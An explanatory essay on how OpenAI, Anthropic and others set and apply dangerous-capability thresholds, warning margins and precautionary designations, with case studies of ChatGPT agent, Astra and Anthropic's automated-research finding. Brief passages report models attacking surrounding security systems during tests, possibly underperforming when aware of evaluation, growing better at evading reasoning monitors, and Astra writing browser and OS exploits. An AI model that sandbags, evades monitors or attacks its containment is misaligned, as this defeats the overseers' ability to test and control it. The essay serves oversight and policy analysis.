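OpenAI calls the measure of research speed a lagging indicator because no one can confirm it until after several months of very fast progress, when a warning would come too late. The other condition, a superhuman research agent, is meant to appear earlier. OpenAI also treats the High threshold in this area as a milestone by which it should have made significant progress on the safety work and security that the Critical threshold will require.

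OpenAI was still using these two levels in late 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a rewrite and a plan to bring together safeguards for training and release. But two weeks later, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) repeated the two conditions for Critical in cybersecurity almost word for word. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 17 November, still has separate sets of biology tests for High and Critical.

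### The older four-level scale

Until April 2025, OpenAI rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in each risk area it tracked. It rated deep research Medium in all four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cybersecurity; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated Medium or lower with its safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it rated High or lower.

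Fortune (2025) reported the change as a relaxation because OpenAI had refused to release anything above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. This is accurate, but the old and new scales rated different things. The old rule applied to the score after safeguards, so OpenAI could release a model with High underlying ability if the model's refusals brought its rating down to Medium. Under the new rules, the same model would stay High, and OpenAI would have to judge separately whether the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI now calls its old practice of repeating capability tests on the safeguarded model flawed. Separating ability from safeguards is an improvement because refusals can fail.

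OpenAI says it dropped Low and Medium because they played no practical part in its work. This is plausible, because the same release rule applied to both. But the lower levels did give the public some warning. In biology, OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low and then o1-preview Medium, and readers of the system cards could see the change. Under the two-level scale, both models would be below High.

Medium was not a very good warning level, though. It covered every model from just above Low to just below High, so it could not show how close a model was to High. The numerical thresholds that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra are more informative, because readers can see how far the model's score is from each one. OpenAI could have kept the old labels as well, but they add little when it publishes both the score and the threshold. If it reports only that a model is below High, readers know less about the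 trend than they did in 2024.

In its review of the 2025 rewrite, AI Lab Watch criticised the framework for containing almost nothing about the tests, which readers have to look for in system cards. It was also moderately worried about the thresholds, particularly in cybersecurity, the only area in which reaching one triggers safeguards against a misaligned model. It added that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a model at Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

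In cybersecurity, the High threshold gave OpenAI about seven months' warning of Critical. The company released the first model it treated as High in February 2026 and designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. It still had to delay parts of Astra's development for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. One case cannot establish how long the interval will usually be, but it suggests that a developer should begin designing safeguards for the higher level as soon as a model reaches the lower one.

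### How other frameworks handle the approach to a threshold

Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, also differ in the kind of help they describe. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches CB-1, the lower threshold, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the scarce expertise needed to develop new weapons. A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could then use the model instead of recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

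Anthropic revised the higher threshold in May 2026, saying that the new wording followed the threat more closely. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to develop such weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In its August Risk Report, a periodic public assessment of its models, Anthropic found that its models might give significant uplift to people trying to develop these weapons but did not meet the new threshold.

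Under the old wording, that finding would have been hard to distinguish from crossing the threshold. There is a reasonable case for the change, because a strong model can significantly help almost any scientist by searching the literature faster, and this does not show that it can replace a missing specialist. But Anthropic changed the threshold when its models were close to it, and a margin below a threshold offers little protection if the threshold rises as models approach it. A developer that revises a threshold could reduce this concern by publishing whether its current models would have crossed the old one and asking outside experts to check. The Next Web points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can now demand an external review of these reports but has not done so.

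Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research in July. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. The revision made clear that the second condition requires overall progress to speed up, so AI tools that only make up for a slowdown from other causes do not meet it, however large their contribution. OpenAI's speed condition for Critical requires a fivefold increase, so if the two companies measured progress in the same way, Anthropic would reach its threshold first.

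A developer can also keep a threshold but change the safeguards required when a model crosses it. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if it can confirm that another company has released a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI must announce the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's.

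Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is the computing power used for training, adjusted for improvements in methods. The company also planned to test models after each fourfold increase. Effective compute could therefore grow fourfold between tests and still need to grow by another factor of 1.5 (6 divided by 4) to reach the threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect its models, because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It also began to require an argument that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. The new approach is more flexible but harder for outsiders to check.

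In the same revision, Anthropic turned a threshold for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint", which is in effect a warning level. If a model reached it, the company would test the model further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but would not automatically have to apply them. In its current policy, Anthropic says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might also be sensible for automated research, but does not define any.

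Google DeepMind came closest to using a warning level as defined here. Its 2025 framework set "alert thresholds" on its tests to flag a model that might reach a dangerous capability before the next round of testing. More recently, in the Gemini 4 Argon safety report, quoted by thezvi, Google stated that it could not rule out that the model without safeguards was approaching Google's first-level thresholds for cyberattacks and for biological information. It also could not rule out that Argon was approaching a Tracked Capability Level for stealth. Google lists Tracked Capability Levels separately from its Critical Capability Levels. A finding that a model may be approaching a threshold is much weaker than a finding that it may have crossed one, and the two are easy to confuse in a summary.

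The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, requires developers that sign it to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people get around. Each developer decides how large the margin is.

### Calculating a margin

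Suppose a developer believes that a system becomes dangerous at 60 points on a test. It expects users to gain 8 points through better prompts, tools and scaffolds. It also tests its models every three months and expects further training to add 2 points a month, or 6 points before the next test. Finally, it allows 4 points for measurement error. The warning level is then

60 − 8 − 6 − 4 = 42

A model that scores 42 today could score 60 before anyone tests it again. The allowance for progress applies while the developer is still training or updating the model. If nobody will train the model further, the developer could leave out the allowance, and the warning level would be 48.

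Small changes in the assumptions can move the result a long way.

| Assumption | Calculation | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 − 8 − 6 − 4 | 42 |
| Tests every six months instead of every three | 60 − 8 − 12 − 4 | 36 |
| Tests every three months, then four months to build safeguards | 60 − 8 − 14 − 4 | 34 |
| Test with 100 tasks | 60 − 8 − 6 − 10 | 36 |

A developer that tests less often needs a wider margin between the warning level and the High threshold. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six, after finding that the shorter interval led its teams to run tests frequently instead of improving them. The margin also has to cover the time needed to build safeguards. If a developer learns of a problem in March and has no protection until July, it has to count the progress made in between. The allowance for measurement error depends on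 the number of tasks in the test. If the tasks are independent and the score is about 42%, a test needs about 600 tasks to keep the 95% margin of error to 4 points either way. With 100 tasks, the margin of error is about 10 points.

The 8 and the 6 are also expected gains, so if the developer's estimates are right on average, the real gains will often be larger. A cautious developer would instead subtract gains that it thinks models will seldom exceed. It should also check that it has not counted an improvement twice, for example by including a new scaffold in both the users' gains and its forecast of progress. It needs a separate allowance for the model deliberately underperforming. If OpenAI finds that a model does this, its framework requires either a test method that overcomes the problem or a conservative upper estimate of what the model would have scored.

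None of this shows that danger begins at 60. If the right figure is 50, the warning level in the example should be 32, and a more precise test would not reveal the mistake. A margin also works only if the test can still measure improvement. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer can, because its models score too close to the maximum.

### How large the later gains can be

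In 2024 METR estimated how much a model's performance could improve after its main training. It gave agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 195 moderately easy tasks in areas such as programming, system administration and answering questions. With the simplest scaffold, GPT-4 completed about 5% of the tasks before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, and the version released in June 2023 completed 30%. METR calculated the gain from unrounded scores as 26 percentage points, about as much as its best agent gained when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo.

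METR then tried to improve the agent itself. It added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. METR concluded that testers should not rely on a model that has not been trained to follow instructions. It also found tentative evidence that large further gains are not easy once a developer has competently trained a model for agent work.

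On this evidence, 8 points is a reasonable starting figure for a finished model, while a developer testing an unfinished one might need 26. But METR had limited access to the models and expected that substantial improvement was still possible. Its tasks also did not specifically test dangerous abilities, which might have more easy gains left because developers had probably worked harder on ordinary tasks. However, METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the original GPT-4, which may have exaggerated the 26-point gain.

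Newer results vary too much to support one margin for every model. In Starace's comparison, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was below 8 points for GPT-5.5 but well above 8 for Claude Opus 4.7. A developer that had tried all three scaffolds would need a smaller margin than one that had tried only the worst. An 8-point margin would have been far too small in the case Barnett and Thiergart cite, where a new scaffold added 66 points.

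Subtracting 8 points also assumes that the same improvement adds 8 points at any starting score. METR's result can instead be applied to the odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Moving from 30% to 38% multiplies the odds by about 1.43. If the same improvement brings a model to a danger level of 60%, the model must have started at about 51%, close to the 52% that subtraction gives. For a danger level of 10%, the starting score would be about 7%, while subtraction gives 2%. The odds may not be the right scale for a particular test, but the comparison shows that the choice of method matters more at 10% than at 60%. A developer can learn more by measuring how scores near its own warning level change when it improves the agent.

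OpenAI's proposal from around the start of December 2026 would face the same difficulty across the whole industry. The company wants AI developers to agree on capability limits and to show that their safeguards are sufficient before a model passes one. It favours relying mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is available early and doesn't depend on a particular set of tasks. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is difficult to compare between laboratories. METR's 26-point gain came from training after the original model was complete, so a limit based only on that model's perplexity would have missed it. Any such limit would need a wide margin or a second test of what the finished agent can do.

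### The costs of wide and narrow margins

Suppose a developer tests 20 models over several years, and 4 of them would become dangerous once users had improved them. A warning level of 42 flags all 4 dangerous models and raises 6 false alarms. A warning level of 52 flags 3 of the dangerous models and raises 2 false alarms, so it misses one dangerous model but avoids 4 false alarms. The lower level is better if missing a dangerous model is more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

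The burden of a false alarm depends on what the warning triggers. A few extra weeks of testing may be minor compared with a catastrophe, but full safeguards are more burdensome. In 2026, for example, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its most capable models during research used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also paused research that involved running code or using the internet until it had moved each workload to a more secure system.

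Customers also bear some of the burden. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defending computer systems and tasks that seem unrelated to security. If a developer applied such safeguards to a model that did not need them, security staff could lose help finding and fixing flaws while attackers used another company's model. Frequent false alarms may also lead staff to take warnings less seriously.

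A narrow margin between the warning level and the High threshold is less of a burden until it proves too small. The developer may then have to stop training at short notice, or find after release that customers can get dangerous help from a model with weak protections. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights needs a wider margin because it can't restrict the model afterward, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers.

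A developer can reduce the burden of a wide margin by responding in stages. In the example, a score of 42 could trigger more testing and a better estimate of how much users might gain. If the better estimate is 3 points instead of 8, the warning level rises to 47 and a model at 44 needs no further action for now. If the estimate rises to 15 points, the warning level falls to 35, and the developer should put safeguards in place before continuing. Anthropic's checkpoint similarly required more evidence and faster preparation first. This approach works only if the developer has decided in advance what follows from each result. Otherwise, a company under pressure to release a model can keep ordering tests until one is reassuring.

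## Treating a system as dangerous without proof

Further tests do not always establish whether a model has reached a threshold, and eventually the developer has to decide how to treat the model without knowing. It may then make a precautionary designation, which means treating the model as having reached the threshold when the evidence neither shows this nor rules it out. The developer applies the safeguards the threshold requires and leaves the factual question open.

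### Met, not ruled out, or treated as met

Suppose the manager of an office building smells something like gas. "We cannot rule out a leak" is a claim about what the manager knows, not a claim that the building has a leak, and it could be true whether the chance of a leak is 3% or 60%. The decision to evacuate depends on that chance, on how bad an explosion would be and on how much trouble an evacuation causes, so a manager could reasonably evacuate while thinking a leak unlikely.

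Developers have taken all of these positions about their models, and one found that its model had not met a threshold but admitted it was unsure.

| Date | System | Threshold | Developer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's High, biology and chemistry | Treated as met |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's High, cybersecurity | Treated as met |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | OpenAI's Critical, cybersecurity | Cannot rule it out |
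| 1 September 2026 | Astra | OpenAI's Critical, cybersecurity | Met |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's threshold for automated research | Not met, but uncertain |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic's research as a whole | Anthropic's threshold for automated research | Met, based on expected progress |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI's High, AI self-improvement | Met |

### The ChatGPT agent decision

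OpenAI summarised its High threshold for biological risk as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. When it released ChatGPT agent, OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the agent met this threshold, but it applied the High safeguards anyway. It explained that earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High and that the agent was somewhat better. OpenAI believed that several recent improvements together could take a model over the threshold, even if each might look minor by itself.

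The evidence was mixed. On tests of practical laboratory knowledge, the agent scored above some expert baselines and below others. It did better on some computer-based tasks. In SecureBio's assessment, it got a perfect score in nearly every run of a task that required writing code to design DNA fragments. It also partly completed a task about obtaining a pathogen, and got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models. Two virologists who tested it for about ten hours found that it could combine background knowledge, experimental design and practical advice in one long answer more effectively than earlier models.

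Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version. They rated its answers about as highly as a specialist's, but found it weaker at longer tasks with tools, perhaps because of technical faults. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. An undergraduate would still need practical skill and judgement, and some of the agent's mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

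The High threshold concerns people with basic technical training, and the experts saw the largest benefit for people with more training than that. But they also warned that the real threat was a resourceful novice who was willing to persist. A careful reader could therefore place the agent just below High or just above it, and precautionary designation is meant for such cases.

In the same system card, however, OpenAI did not treat the agent as High in cybersecurity. It found that the agent performed about as well as o3 and was "likewise" below High, though it gave the same warning that its tests might have missed some of the agent's ability.

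### The argument for acting early

OpenAI's reasoning about biology needs four premises. It stated the first two in the card and left the others implicit.

1. Earlier models were close to the threshold, and small gains accumulate.
2. Tests give a lower bound on ability, so the agent may be more capable than its scores suggest.
3. Adding safeguards too late would do more damage than adding them too early.
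4. The developer can afford the safeguards.

If these are true, the developer doesn't need to believe that the agent is probably dangerous. Let p be the chance that the agent is over the threshold, L the harm to expect if a dangerous agent goes out without the stronger safeguards, e the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and C their cost. The safeguards are worth having when

p × e × L > C

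If the harm would be 100 times the cost of the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent half of it, they are worth having whenever the probability that the agent has reached High is above 2%. If the harm would be only four times the cost, the probability has to be above 50%. OpenAI gave no figure for any of these quantities, so outsiders cannot tell how likely it thought it was that the agent had reached High.

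The premise about accumulating gains matters because a developer that compares each model only with the last can miss the crossing of a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60 points and successive models score 52, 54, 56, 58 and 60 on a test with a margin of error of 4 points. Each comparison will show no clear difference. If the developer reasons each time that the old model was below the threshold and the new one is about the same, it will eventually treat a model that scores 60 as safe. OpenAI's argument about cybersecurity in the ChatGPT agent system card has this form. The argument did no harm there if o3 was well below the High threshold, but it would be a poor way to judge a model whose predecessor was already close to it.

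However, the accumulation of gains shows only that some model in the series will cross the threshold if progress continues, not that ChatGPT agent was that model. Gains in one skill also may not make up for a lack of progress in another. The agent had become better at finding and combining published information, but it did no better than earlier models on unpublished virology questions. If a novice's main obstacle is hands-on troubleshooting, an agent can keep improving at literature searches without removing that obstacle. The claim that earlier models were close to the threshold had also become slightly weaker, because OpenAI lowered o3's score on finding errors in laboratory procedures in the same system card.

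Every test gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, so that fact alone would require OpenAI to treat all its models as High in every area. It justifies a precaution only when ability that the testers missed could plausibly bring the model up to the threshold. This may explain why OpenAI treated biology and cybersecurity differently. The agent had beaten the 80th-percentile expert on one biology test, but it had not broken into a simulated online shop in any of its unaided cybersecurity trials.

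The case for acting early is strongest when the developer cannot undo the harm. OpenAI could restrict ChatGPT agent after release, but it could not take back instructions the agent had already given. It could, however, loosen safeguards that proved unnecessary. This caution can burden legitimate users. The experts expected graduate students and researchers from other fields to benefit most from the agent, and biology filters are likely to interrupt them too. The safeguards also prevent less harm if an attacker can easily switch to an unrestricted model of similar ability.

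How much a precautionary designation demands of a developer depends on the threshold. According to OpenAI's summary of its framework, a High designation in AI self-improvement requires only security controls, a High designation in biology also requires protection against misuse before release, and a Critical designation can halt development.

By July 2025 OpenAI had already done some of the work on safeguards. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that the company described its plans for stronger biological safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached High. Having safeguards nearly ready makes it easier to designate a model High as a precaution. The concern is that a developer with no safeguards ready has a strong incentive to find that its model is below the threshold.

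Later studies did not settle whether the agent had reached High. The laboratory trial with 153 novices was too imprecise, and the computer-based study did not test laboratory work. Even a clear finding of no uplift would not have shown that the designation was a mistake, just as an evacuation can be the right decision even if there turns out to be no leak.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI used the same approach in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, as High. In September it still called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model it had "treated as" High in cybersecurity, so it had apparently never decided whether the model met the threshold. Later models made the question less important, since by August OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as assessed at High.

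OpenAI went from uncertainty to a finding about Astra in 25 days. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of internal tests that showed large advances in cybersecurity and in coding by agents, but it published no scores.

OpenAI nevertheless immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and restricted the model's access to networks and tools. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing, so that security staff could interrupt dangerous actions. The Critical level requires safeguards during development, so waiting until release to take precautions would have been too late.

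By 1 September OpenAI had much stronger evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. Its training data could have included information about the known browser flaws in that test, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in the same browser component. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. During this test it also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

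In further tests led by experts, Astra built attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system. The browser attack began when the browser opened a file, then escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. On the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. OpenAI concluded from all this that Astra met the Critical threshold.

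The published evidence still falls a little short of the first route to Critical, which requires unaided attacks on "many" well-protected systems. OpenAI described successes against one browser, one operating system and one browser component, and did not say how much the experts helped. A model that can successfully attack a modern browser can probably do the same to other well-protected systems, and OpenAI may have had results it did not publish. But even a finding that a model "meets" a threshold can include a judgement about how far a few successes generalise.

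Precaution worked as intended in Astra's case. If OpenAI had waited for the September evidence before acting, the model would have spent more than three additional weeks in research systems with weaker controls. However, one correct warning cannot show how often such warnings will be false alarms.

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to meet OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement and be released outside the company. OpenAI found that the related model GPT-6.2 Sol did not meet the threshold. In his review of the system card on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz lists five tests behind the decision. They cover diagnosing failed research experiments, writing faster code for OpenAI's own chips, speeding up the training of a small language model, improving an already trained model, and building models for machine-learning competitions. In September, GPT-6 Astra had scored below the High threshold on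 the test of diagnosing failed experiments.

Mowshowitz calls the improvement in training speed "a huge jump". He thinks the five tests are incomplete by themselves but good enough when combined with the experience of staff who use the model. He also points out that Sol and Astra score nearly the same on OpenAI's general index of ability but differ substantially on several other tests. The High rating therefore depends heavily on which tests OpenAI considers relevant to research.

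For biology, OpenAI kept GPT-6.2 Astra at High and began preparing for Critical by developing four threat scenarios, a different approach from the one it had taken to cybersecurity in August. On OpenAI's tests, the model did slightly worse than its predecessor at the High level and slightly better at the Critical level. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. Mowshowitz suspects that the model noticed it was being tested and held back, though chance and differences between the tests could also explain the pattern. He doubts that the model had reached Critical but isn't confident that it had not.

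### A threshold judged not crossed

Anthropic faced a similar decision in November 2026 about its threshold for automated research, particularly whether AI progress had doubled in speed. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that doubling means making the progress in one year that the company would expect in two at the earlier rate. This is different from doubling the productivity of researchers, who may still have to wait for experiments to finish. Anthropic has to compare its progress both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has made without such help. The policy applies when the company "will observe or expect" the doubling.

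In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because its staff survey was too small and crude to reveal much about the overall risk. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible.

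METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, where it conducted about 15 staff interviews and had access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) reports that METR took no payment. METR published two documents on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. In it, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

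The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates how fast the company was improving its models by October. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems) quotes the main findings. METR thinks Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its more precise estimate of 1.9 times comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

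| Estimate | Models covered | Speed compared with earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| METR's calculation from Anthropic's private August report | Models up to 15 July | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | Without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| METR in November | Anthropic's models, including new unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR in November | Models from all developers | 1.4 |
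| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | Anthropic's models, including Mythos 5.2 | 1.88 (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28) |

The estimates do not all measure the same thing, since the 1.97 comes from one of the leading indicators in the August report and the others come from trends in benchmark scores. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 because METR had data on newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three recent models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that were unreleased when METR studied them. Anthropic finished training the last of them in September and October.

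Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3, according to Mowshowitz's review of its system card in thezvi, and METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR's estimate is for the company as a whole and also covers Model 4, so Anthropic could claim that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold without contradicting that estimate.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' reasons

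In the system card of 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The central estimate of 1.88 times the earlier speed supports this, since Anthropic would make about 22 and a half months' worth of progress in a year, six weeks short of a doubling. A model can also reach the threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, but Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to doing so. METR agreed that the model was unlikely to be able to automate the company's research completely.

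Some of METR's caveats also favour Anthropic. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method used. Including models from other developers lowered it to 1.4, perhaps because the figures for Anthropic's earlier models were too low. Mowshowitz himself acknowledges that some of the change in Anthropic's trend may reflect the company catching up with OpenAI on the index.

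Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic cannot conclude that the threshold had not been met from an estimate just below two with a range that extends well above it. Anthropic repeated its calculation 100 times, and 32 of the results were two or higher. The company therefore could not confidently rule out a doubling, although these results do not translate exactly into a 32% probability of one. Mowshowitz also thinks it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened the model's research ability to keep the estimate below two. The evidence for this is thin, since the stronger early version could have differed from the released one for many other reasons.

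Anthropic wrote that its use of Mythos 5.2 did not double the speed of its overall research, but under the policy AI does not have to cause the whole doubling. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If overall progress were 2.2 times as fast as before, and AI were responsible for 80% of the increase of 1.2, AI alone would have raised the speed to 1.96 times its earlier level. Anthropic's sentence would then be true even though overall progress had more than doubled.

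Productivity estimates do not resolve the disagreement. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines Anthropic's earlier argument that doubling the speed of progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed. If employees had become four times as productive, the required gain would be about fortyfold. Redwood Research guesses that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. By October, employees estimated in informal polls that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which is well short of 40 but more than twice Redwood Research's figure. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

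The benchmark trend can also lag behind the research. A new model's score reflects work that Anthropic did months earlier, with the help of older models. By the time the trend shows a clear doubling, the company may have been working at that speed for some time. Because the policy uses the word "expect", Anthropic can act before the doubling is clear in the trend.

Anthropic used this part of the policy one day after publishing the system card, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company filed an amended registration statement on 10 November, which also set the price range. In an earlier version, on 2 November, Anthropic had warned that it might meet the threshold "imminently". Zinner found that in the amended version it had added a sentence saying that it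 had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and had removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

Zinner points out that the system card and the filing can both be correct, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's future. Mowshowitz replies that current progress already meets the threshold. The evidence on observed progress is nearly even, perhaps slightly in Anthropic's favour. But Anthropic could not distinguish its estimate from two, so "we cannot rule it out" would have been more accurate than "not met". OpenAI had described Astra that way in August.

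OpenAI's precautionary designation of ChatGPT agent as High reflected uncertainty about a system it already had, whereas Anthropic based its determination on what it expected of systems it had yet to build. Acting on a forecast gives a company more time to prepare but leaves outsiders less to examine. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

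It is also unclear how much the determination will change in practice. Anthropic's policy calls for recording critical development work, using AI to look for threats from staff and AI systems, and doing more ambitious security research and alignment tests. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic will not commit to following alone. The company wrote in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

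### What outsiders can check

Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High in AI self-improvement when it could have avoided the issue, and Anthropic with letting METR investigate. A public designation is useful even when the evidence is incomplete, because customers, governments and other developers learn that the company is worried, and the company has to explain itself if it later applies weaker safeguards to a similar model.

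The main objection is that the decision depends on judgements outsiders cannot examine. OpenAI did not disclose which result would have kept ChatGPT agent below High, and on 7 August it published no test results for Astra. Mowshowitz has the same complaint about Anthropic and fears that its approach may miss the model that finally crosses a threshold.

Giving an outside evaluator access answers only part of this objection, because readers may still see little of the evidence behind the evaluator's conclusions. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the removal. METR also judged that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research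 group says*.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) published in full, he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR is worried about. He also promises a report on where Anthropic stands under its policy. His argument is a good reason not to publish the details, but it doesn't justify withholding them from everyone. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. A government body or a second evaluator could also check METR's conclusions in confidence.

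Safeguards are even harder to verify than designations. OpenAI reported that, in tests of attempts to get around cybersecurity restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt against Astra had the same independent chance of success, a person who made ten would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once. The refusal rate does not include the additional protection from classifiers and account monitoring, so it does not show how well the whole system works.

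OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding security systems instead of solving a difficult task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's announcement did not give the number of tests, and no attempts in 20 tests would be much weaker evidence than none in 500. Astra was also aware of being tested and may have held back for that reason, which more tests of the same kind would not rule out.

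A safeguard can also become weaker as models improve. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning, and it showed more signs of recognising evaluations. OpenAI disclosed both results and strengthened its monitoring and containment. But a developer that relied on the same safeguards for each new model would be making the same mistake about protection that developers make about danger when they compare a model only with its predecessor.

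Companies could make precautionary designations more informative by publishing with each one what evidence would confirm or remove it and when they will next review it. OpenAI's second announcement about Astra came close, replacing "cannot rule out" with a finding and giving some of the evidence. OpenAI has not published a comparable conclusion about whether ChatGPT agent reached High. If a company never does such a review, it can get credit for caution even though nobody learns whether its first judgement was right.
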